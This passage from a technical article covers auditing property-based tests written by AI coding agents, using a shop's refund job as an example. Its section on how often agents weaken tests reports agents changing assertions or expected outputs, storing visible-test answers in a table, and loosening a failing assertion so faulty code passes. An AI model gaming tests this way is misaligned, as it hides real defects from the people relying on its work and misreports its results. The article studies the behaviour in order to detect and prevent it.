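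The fuzzer MetaMut found 23 compiler crashes, and another fuzzer, GrayC, found four. The agent's tests also found four, none of which the fuzzers had found. The agent wasn't looking for crashes, and the compiler fuzzers couldn't detect a program that compiled but gave the wrong answer. For PostgreSQL, the fuzzer SQLancer does check results, but only with one fixed relation between a query and the parts it can be split into. Compilers and databases are therefore worth testing with both kinds of tool. The shop doesn't have this option, because most business software has no specialised fuzzer.

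### What to do with a failing test

The evidence above supports a fairly simple procedure for a person or an agent:

1. Reproduce the failure outside the test, starting from a fresh state.
2. Check that a real user or caller could supply the input.
3. Find where the program promises the property.
4. Decide whether the code is wrong, the test is wrong or the specification is unclear.

Reproducing the failure guards against mistakes in the test. For example, the agent's report about Easter includes a test that catches every exception, even those from its own failed assertions, so the test as printed can never fail. But a separate script in the report shows the dates that aren't Sundays.

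A failure is best reproduced by the route a user would take. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs in 11 web applications, partly with a tool that works out failing inputs from the code instead of drawing them at random. One of the researchers reviewed 100 of the reproduced bugs without knowing which method had found them. The reviewer judged as real 82% of the bugs that a test could trigger through a public entry point, but only 4 of the 18 that appeared only when a test called the function directly. Many of the rejected bugs needed an input that the user interface would have blocked.

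If the input is invalid, the generator should be corrected, with a note listing the inputs it now excludes. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function and then stopped generating the inputs that caused it. Anyone who kept the final test but not the report would have had no record of the failure.

Testers should look for a promise first in the manual, the written requirements or the owner's original request. A function's name is much weaker evidence. The Easter report described a reproducible failure for a valid year, but it fell short at this step because there was no promise that the date would be a Sunday in Python's calendar. According to the Hypothesis developers, the agent had assumed that the function used the same calendar throughout.

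After these checks, there are three possible conclusions:

| Conclusion | Example from the shop | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code is wrong | The nightly job refunds 50.00 after an earlier refund of 20.00 | Repair the job and keep the failing order as an example test |
| The test is wrong | The generator draws a refund of −5.00, which every screen rejects | Correct the generator |
| The specification is unclear | The cancellation fee is 5.00, but only 3.00 is left to refund | Ask the owner and write down the answer |

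One of the agent's cronie tests shows how the steps work on a real bug. The schedule `* * * * */2` should run a job every minute on every second day of the week, starting with Sunday. For a period that began on a Sunday, cronie's tool for listing upcoming runs also listed a run at midnight on Monday. A programmer can reproduce this with one command. The input is valid according to the manual: "Step values are also permitted after an asterisk." Under the same manual's definition of the days, this schedule doesn't include Monday.

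But the test took its expected times from a 92-line scheduler model that the agent had also written. A mistake in that model would have caused the same kind of failure. A reviewer should therefore check the failing case against the manual, not the model. Here the manual agrees with the model, so the code is wrong. Cronie's maintainers have confirmed all 13 bugs the researchers reported.

### What the review costs

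If a share *p* of failures is real and each takes *t* minutes to review, finding one real bug takes an average of

> t / p minutes.

If 30% of failures are real bugs and we assume each failure takes 20 minutes to review, finding one real bug takes about 67 minutes of review. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, report that developers at Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm from a tool that searches code for likely faults without running it. A failing test should be easier to review because it includes an input that reproduces the problem, but finding out what the program was supposed to do can take much longer.

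| What someone reviews | Share that is real | Review time per real bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw failures in Long and colleagues' study | 2.8% | 12 hours |
| Proptest-AI's failures | 13% | 2.5 hours |
| Failures from the agent's tests on ten programs | 30% | 67 minutes |
| The agent's reports on Python packages | 56% | 36 minutes |
| Failures flagged by Long and colleagues' agent | 91% | 22 minutes |

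These figures are rough. The confidence interval for the 30% alone gives a range of 42 minutes to two hours. The last row also doesn't account for bugs the agent missed.

Dismissing false alarms quickly saves a lot of time. If 30% of reports are real bugs, and a real bug takes 20 minutes to confirm, cutting the time to recognise a false alarm from 20 minutes to five reduces the average time per real bug from 67 minutes to about 32. That's a good reason to check the input early in the procedure, and to have an agent do the first three steps and quote the promise it found. A person then only has to read the quotation and the failing case.

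### New code with thin documentation

Most of the programs in these studies are mature and were written mainly by people. Users have had years to find the obvious bugs, and the manuals are detailed. Code that an agent wrote last week has had little use and lacks a detailed manual, and these two differences affect the review in opposite ways.

New code probably has more bugs than mature code, so a larger share of its test failures would be real. Suppose tests of a mature program produce three real failures and seven false alarms. If each failure takes 20 minutes to review, that is 67 minutes per bug. If a new program has five times as many bugs and the same number of false alarms, 15 of its 22 failures are real (68%), and review takes 29 minutes per bug.

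Shukla and colleagues found even higher shares in the 25 applications that agents had built. The language model that had written the tests also reviewed the failures, and it linked 193 of 204 failing tests to a bug for one testing method and 186 of 193 for the other. The testing agents had already removed failures they considered false alarms. These results are encouraging but not comparable with the 30%, which came from people judging unfiltered failures.

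Thin documentation makes each failure harder to judge. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 sets of changes by coding agents and found that 63.2% changed code without updating any documentation file. Some of these changes needed no update, and the count excludes docstrings. The data end in August 2025 and include no comparison with human programmers. Still, many projects written by agents probably lack the manual that a reviewer would consult in the third step, so reviewers will have to ask the owner about more failures.

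An agent without documentation will also take more of its properties from the code. This happened with the two language-model servers in Naziri and colleagues' study, where 38% of the properties were stated in code. In new code, such a property may repeat the fault, for example if the agent takes it from a "return the whole payment" comment in the nightly job.

Shukla and colleagues avoided this in one of their two methods by having the agent write its rules from the requirements before it opened the code. The two methods found 169 bugs, of which 56 turned up only with this requirements-first method, 43 only with the code-first method, and 70 with both. The bugs that only the requirements-first method found more often involved wrong calculations or wrong changes of state. These are closer to the nightly job's fault than the badly handled inputs that dominated the code-first method's list.

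The requests people type when building software with an agent can usually serve as a source of requirements, and saving them with the code takes almost no effort. If the shop's owner once wrote "when we've already refunded part of an order, only pay back the rest", that sentence is enough to decide that the nightly job is wrong.

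## Auditing a property that an agent wrote

Saving the owner's sentence settles what the nightly job should do, but an agent still has to turn that sentence into a test, and the test may pass on the faulty job. A wrongly passing test is more dangerous than a false alarm because someone will investigate a failure, while people usually accept a pass without checking it.

### Five tests that the faulty job passes

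The tests below all concern the original nightly job, which refunds 50.00 on an order of 50.00 even if the shop has already refunded 20.00. Some of them share these lines:

```python
CENTS = st.integers(1, 10_000)

def after_job(earlier, rest):
    order = Order(paid=earlier + rest, refunded=earlier)
    nightly_job.cancel(order)
    return order
```

The simplest weakness is an assertion that checks too little:

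```python
@given(CENTS, CENTS)
def test_job_refunds_the_customer(earlier, rest):
    assert after_job(earlier, rest).refunded > earlier
```

The total refunded rises from 20.00 to 70.00, so the test passes. It would also pass if the job refunded a single cent.

A stricter assertion doesn't help if the expected amount comes from the code under test:

```python
@given(CENTS, CENTS)
def test_job_refunds_the_right_amount(earlier, rest):
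    due = nightly_job.amount_due(paid=earlier + rest, refunded=earlier)
    assert after_job(earlier, rest).refunded == earlier + due
```

The job itself calls `amount_due` to work out the refund, so the amount it pays always matches the amount the function returns, which is 50.00 in this example. Some of the properties in Canedo's air traffic simulator had the same flaw.

A test can also have a good assertion and discard the inputs that matter:

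```python
@given(st.sampled_from([0, 500, 2000]), CENTS)
def test_job_never_refunds_too_much(earlier, rest):
    assume(earlier == 0)          # start from a clean order
    order = after_job(earlier, rest)
    assert order.refunded <= order.paid
```

The call to `assume` discards every order with an earlier refund, and those are the only orders the job gets wrong. A test can make the same mistake less visibly by discarding whatever the program rejects. Naziri and colleagues note that their agent's PostgreSQL test skips queries the server rejects, and its Clang test skips programs that don't compile. Neither test can detect a server or compiler that wrongly rejects valid input. In the shop, a test that skipped rejected input would miss a nightly job that rejected every cancellation of an order with an earlier refund.

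Testers call a property *vacuous* if it passes because it checks nothing that could fail, or because it discards the inputs that matter. In chip design, tools can look for such properties automatically. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write properties for chips, gives the example of a rule that applies only when a counter is above 1. If the counter is stuck at 0 or 1, the rule never applies and so can never fail, and the vacuity check discards it.

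The next test seems to compare two routes:

```python
@given(CENTS, CENTS)
def test_website_and_job_agree(earlier, rest):
    a = Order(paid=earlier + rest, refunded=earlier)
    b = Order(paid=earlier + rest, refunded=earlier)
    refunds.cancel(a, source="website")
    refunds.cancel(b, source="job")
    assert a.refunded == b.refunded
```

Suppose `refunds.cancel` is a helper behind the website's route, `source` only changes what the helper logs, and the nightly job has its own refund code. This test never runs the nightly job's code, so it compares the helper with itself.

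*Mocks*, stand-ins that replace part of a program during a test, can have the same effect. If a mock of the refund calculation always returns 30.00, every route that uses it will refund 30.00. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to test code added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. But Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repositories and found no clear difference in how often new tests created mocks. The gap may therefore be due more to which projects use agents than to the agents themselves.

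Finally, an agent can weaken a good assertion after it fails:

```python
assert order.refunded <= order.paid             # before: fails
assert order.refunded <= order.paid + earlier   # after: passes
```

For the order of 50.00, the new limit is 70.00, exactly the total the job pays back. A reviewer with many other changes to read could easily mistake this edit for a correction.

### How often agents weaken tests

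Agents sometimes change tests instead of fixing the code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists behaviours seen in programming tasks, including altering the oracle (for example, by changing an assertion or an expected output) and writing code that handles only the cases in the visible tests.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on visible and hidden tests for long programming tasks. Agents pass the visible tests but do worse on the hidden ones, and the gap is larger for more complex tasks and for weaker models. Some agents built features that worked separately but didn't share their data, which is a common source of path-dependent flaws. Others stored the answers to the visible tests in a table.

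Benchmarks like these reward an agent for passing tests, so they may exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary projects. Milanese and colleagues searched real pull requests for the plainest form of weakening, in which an existing test loses all its assertions. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified with an agent's help and 0.49% of those modified by people alone. Most of the losses were in a few projects, and some may be harmless, since the assertions may have moved into a helper function. The researchers concluded that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. Their count would also miss the edit above, which leaves an assertion in place.

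Some tools offer such edits as a possible repair. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes a coding tool that derives properties from written requirements. When a property fails, Kiro can change the code, or it can suggest a change to the code, the test or the requirement. Any of these can be the right response, but changing the test or the requirement can also hide a real failure.

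### One misreading in both the code and the test

A property can avoid all five weaknesses and still pass when the job is wrong, if both are based on the same misreading of the requirement. If a model takes "We refund every cancelled order in full" to mean returning the whole payment, even when the shop has already refunded part of it, the model may write that mistake into both the job and the property.

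A model is more likely to repeat a mistake if it can see the faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for three collections of short exercises. For each exercise, the researchers kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to detect and asked the models to write tests.

Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code. In a separate comparison, giving a model both the description and the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap.

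The tests written from the description ran no more of the code than the other tests. They were often less likely to expose a difference between the faulty and correct programs, but their expected results were right more often. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly finds that coverage can indicate how well a model's tests detect bugs if the model wrote them from correct code, but is a poor guide if it wrote them from faulty code.

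These experiments used example tests, short exercises and mostly small models, so the exact figures won't apply to a current agent writing properties for a shop. But starting a new conversation without the code takes almost no effort. It is only a partial remedy, because even the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults, though these were difficult ones.

### What a second model adds

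Another possible remedy is to have a different model write the property. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *N-version programming* relies on a similar assumption. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all the programs run, and the system uses the majority answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 student programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

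Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents. The program reads a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor, based on 15 mostly geometric conditions. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial check of 200 random cases and went on to a test of one million. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the expected number of inputs on which at least two programs fail is

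> 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁), where P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = Σ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i}(1 − pⱼ).

P₀ is the probability that no program fails, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. The formula predicts about 115 shared failures, but there were 429. One very faulty program raises the prediction, so this comparison understates how similar the programs were. For the 13 programs written in Pascal, the formula predicts fewer than three shared failures, but there were 419.

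Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but their detailed analysis points mostly to a mathematical shortcut. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second has a radius of 5. If the limit is 8, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. Ambiguity in the specification does explain a smaller group of failures, in conditions that involve angles.

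A clearer specification can remove an ambiguity, but it won't necessarily stop several models from taking the same wrong shortcut. The initial check was also unlikely to reveal the shortcut, because a program that fails on 419 of a million random inputs has only an 8% chance of failing on at least one of 200.

Changing the agent helped a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different agents. Majority voting among three programs helped more, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst result from 10,469 to 419. A mistake remains after voting only if at least two of the three programs make it.

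In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs produced only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

The models in both experiments wrote programs, so the results are indirect evidence about properties. The more direct evidence is no more encouraging. In Holloway and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference whether a model wrote properties for its own code or another model's. A second model is therefore worth using, but its agreement with the first is weaker confirmation than it seems.

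Disagreement is more informative, because it often reveals something the specification left open. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes using AI to build five versions of a drawing application from one specification. When a user dragged a colour's saturation down to zero and back up, two versions returned the original green and two returned red. The specification didn't cover this case, so Hickey added a rule. Most such gaps appeared as soon as there was a second version. This is one developer's account of one project, but the idea takes little effort to try. The owner can use two models to generate the expected refunds for a few awkward orders, then decide the cases where the results differ.

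### Measuring a property's strength with wrong code

To find out whether a property is strong enough, a tester can run it on code that is deliberately wrong. Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, the study that introduced Proptest-AI, used this idea in one of its three measures:

- A test is *valid* if it runs without errors, not counting failed assertions.
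- It is *sound* if it asserts only what must be true.
- Its *property coverage* is the share of documented properties whose violation it can detect.

To measure property coverage, the researchers had a model write a function that calls the real one and then changes its output to break a property. For example, the running totals of 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 6. Returning them in reverse order breaks the rule that running totals of positive numbers never fall, so a test that covers this rule should fail. GPT-4, the best model, covered 20.5% of the 200 documented properties across 40 Python functions.

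That figure is out of date, but the three measures are still useful. A test can be valid and sound while checking almost nothing, like the first test in this section. Measuring soundness takes some care with new code. Vikram and colleagues treated a test as unsound if it failed on the real library, which is reasonable for a mature library like NumPy. On the shop's code, the same rule would reject the correct refund property because the nightly job violates it.

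Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, turn this kind of check into a way of improving properties. Their system, PROBE (unrelated to the study of that name by Paina and colleagues), works as follows:

1. A planner proposes a property and has to cite evidence for it, such as a sentence in the documentation or a mathematical identity.
2. A generator writes the test and runs it.
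3. Once the test passes, a validator tries to write a wrong version of the program that also passes.
4. If the validator succeeds, the planner strengthens the property, the generator rewrites the test, and the process repeats up to a set limit.

For example, if a property requires only that a sorting function's output is in order, the validator can satisfy it with a function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on for any list. PROBE would then look for a property that also compares the output's elements with the input's.

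The researchers compared PROBE with models working alone on 82 functions for which every tool had produced a passing test. An independent program made 695 mutants of these functions.

| Model | Mutants caught, model alone | Mutants caught, with PROBE | Cost, model alone | Cost, with PROBE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-80B | 68.2% | 78.0% | $12 | $35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.2% | 77.3% | $0.41 | $6.07 |
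| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 76.7% | $19 | $86 |

Removing the validator's attempts to write wrong code lowered the scores by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points on a similar set of functions, so this step seems to account for much of the gain. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 caught 70.8%. A manual review found that all 20 of its sampled tests were correct, compared with 19 of PROBE's 20, but Claude Code's properties were weaker on average.

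For example, one planted fault caused a function that marks the first and last items of a sequence to mark ordinary items as last too. A model's own tests checked the length of the output and the mark on the first item, so they missed the fault. PROBE's test caught it by counting the marks.

Li and colleagues also used PROBE to look for bugs in 21 Python libraries. After checking the failures by hand, they submitted 56 reports. Maintainers confirmed 45 previously unknown bugs and have resolved 32 of them, some by correcting the documentation. In one case, a cryptography library could write a certificate name as text but couldn't read it back if the name ended with a space.

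This approach can't correct a misreading of the documentation, as PROBE's one incorrect test in the manual review shows. According to its documentation, a function in the algebra library SymPy returns "<" if a is less than b, so PROBE required x² to come before x³. But the function compares broad classes of growth, and both powers belong to the same class. The validator uses the same reading of the documentation to determine what counts as wrong code, so if that reading is mistaken, strengthening the property only enforces the mistake more strictly.

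### The audit in order

A person checking an agent's property can follow six steps. Their experimental support varies a good deal:

| Step | What it can reveal | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves the property in plain words | A misread requirement | Sound practice without a direct experiment |
| The test's author works from the specification, not the code | Expected results copied from a fault | A controlled experiment, but with example tests |
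| Someone confirms that each path runs | Two calls that reach the same helper | Sound practice without a direct experiment |
| Someone counts the discarded inputs | Missing histories | Studies show the problem, but none tests the remedy |
| Someone plants mutants in one path at a time | Weak assertions and narrow generators | Experiments with ordinary mutants, none with this kind |
| A person approves later edits | A weakened property | Sound practice without a direct experiment |

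The owner shouldn't have to read Python to approve the property. A short statement with two examples is enough: "However an order is cancelled, the customer ends up with exactly what they paid, counting earlier refunds. If they paid 50.00 and we already refunded 20.00, they get 30.00. If we already refunded all 50.00, they get nothing more." The examples matter because the owner might agree to "refund in full" without noticing that it has two meanings. The statement should also list any orders the test leaves out.

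An agent then writes the test in a new conversation. It needs the approved statement, the requirements, the list of entry points and instructions for creating an order, but not the code that calculates refunds. If it has access to the whole repository, it may read that code anyway, so it's safer to give it a folder containing only what it needs. A vague specification isn't a reason to show it the code. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the task descriptions vaguer, tests written from them still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code.

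To check that the test reaches the nightly job, the programmer can temporarily make the job raise an error on its first line. If the test still passes, it either never runs the job or hides errors, and both are serious defects. The programmer should repeat this check for each route. It's risky to assume that existing tests will cover a new path, because Dipongkor and colleagues found that in 64.8% of agents' Python pull requests, no existing test ran any of the changed lines.

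The total number of discarded inputs is less important than which inputs remain. In the test with `assume(earlier == 0)`, about a third of the inputs survive, which might look acceptable. But none of them has an earlier refund. Hypothesis has a function called `event` for counting such cases:

```python
event("earlier refund" if earlier else "no earlier refund")
```

If this line comes after the call to `assume`, the statistics will show how many of the remaining inputs fall into each group. A stateful test should also count which route cancelled each order, since a test could include many earlier refunds and many nightly cancellations without ever combining the two. Discarded inputs were one of the main reasons property tests missed bugs in PBT-Bench, so this check is worthwhile even without an experiment that tests it.

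### Twelve one-path mutants

Most mutation tools change the program wherever they can. If the change is in a function that all three routes use, the routes remain consistent and a path-equivalence relation correctly passes. To measure whether a test can detect disagreement, the programmer has to break one route and leave the others alone. The easiest way is to spoil the route's result, as Vikram and colleagues did with library functions:

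```python
def job_one_cent_short(order):
    nightly_job.cancel(order)
    order.refunded -= 1
```

After repairing the original fault, the programmer replaces `nightly_job.cancel` with this function in the list of routes and runs the test. The repair comes first because a failure on a mutant is informative only if the test passes on the unmodified program.

Consider an audit of the test that cancels three identical orders by the three routes and compares their status and total refund. The auditor plants four faults in each route:

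| Planted fault | Customer's route | Support staff's route | Nightly job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores earlier refunds | caught | caught | caught |
| Refunds one cent too little | caught | caught | caught |
| Leaves the order open | caught | caught | caught |
| Pays again after a full refund | missed | missed | missed |

The test catches 9 of the 12 mutants, or 75%. With so few mutants, that percentage is very uncertain. The Wilson formula, which Naziri and colleagues used for their small samples, gives a 95% interval of

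> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.75, n = 12 and z = 1.96, the interval is about 47% to 91%. Catching 36 of 48 mutants would also be 75%, but the interval would narrow to 61% to 85%. The formula assumes that the mutants are a random sample of possible faults and that the results are independent. Neither holds here, because the auditor chose the faults and all three misses have the same cause. The interval is a useful reason not to read too much into the 75%, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many real faults the test would catch.

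The misses are more useful than the score. All three come from the generator, which never creates an order that the shop has already refunded in full. If the shop allows such orders, one change includes them:

```python
rest=st.just(0) | st.integers(1, 10_000)
```

The test should now catch all 12 mutants. But the programmer changed it in response to those mutants, so a score of 12 out of 12 would be weak evidence that it catches other faults. A fair measurement needs new mutants, preferably from someone who hasn't read the test.

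No study in this field has measured whether a property that catches one-path mutants is also likely to catch real path-dependent flaws. The support for using these mutants comes from experiments such as PROBE's, where deliberately wrong code exposed weak properties. One-path mutants apply the same idea to path-dependent flaws.

### Approving later edits

Requirements change, so a property sometimes has to change too. If the shop introduces a 5.00 cancellation fee, a property that requires a full refund will be wrong. An agent should be able to propose a new version but not put it into use by itself. Many code-hosting services can require a named person to approve changes to particular files. The protected files should include the generators, the preconditions and functions such as `observe`, because an agent can weaken a test through any of them without changing an assertion.

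The mutants also make these edits easier to judge. The reviewer runs the old and new versions of the test on the same mutants and looks for any that only the old version caught. The weakened assertion from earlier in this section raised the limit from `order.paid` to `order.paid + earlier`. The old assertion catches a nightly job that ignores earlier refunds, and the new one doesn't. A reviewer who might have missed the added `+ earlier` in the code can then ask the agent why the shop should now be allowed to pay back 70.00 on an order of 50.00.
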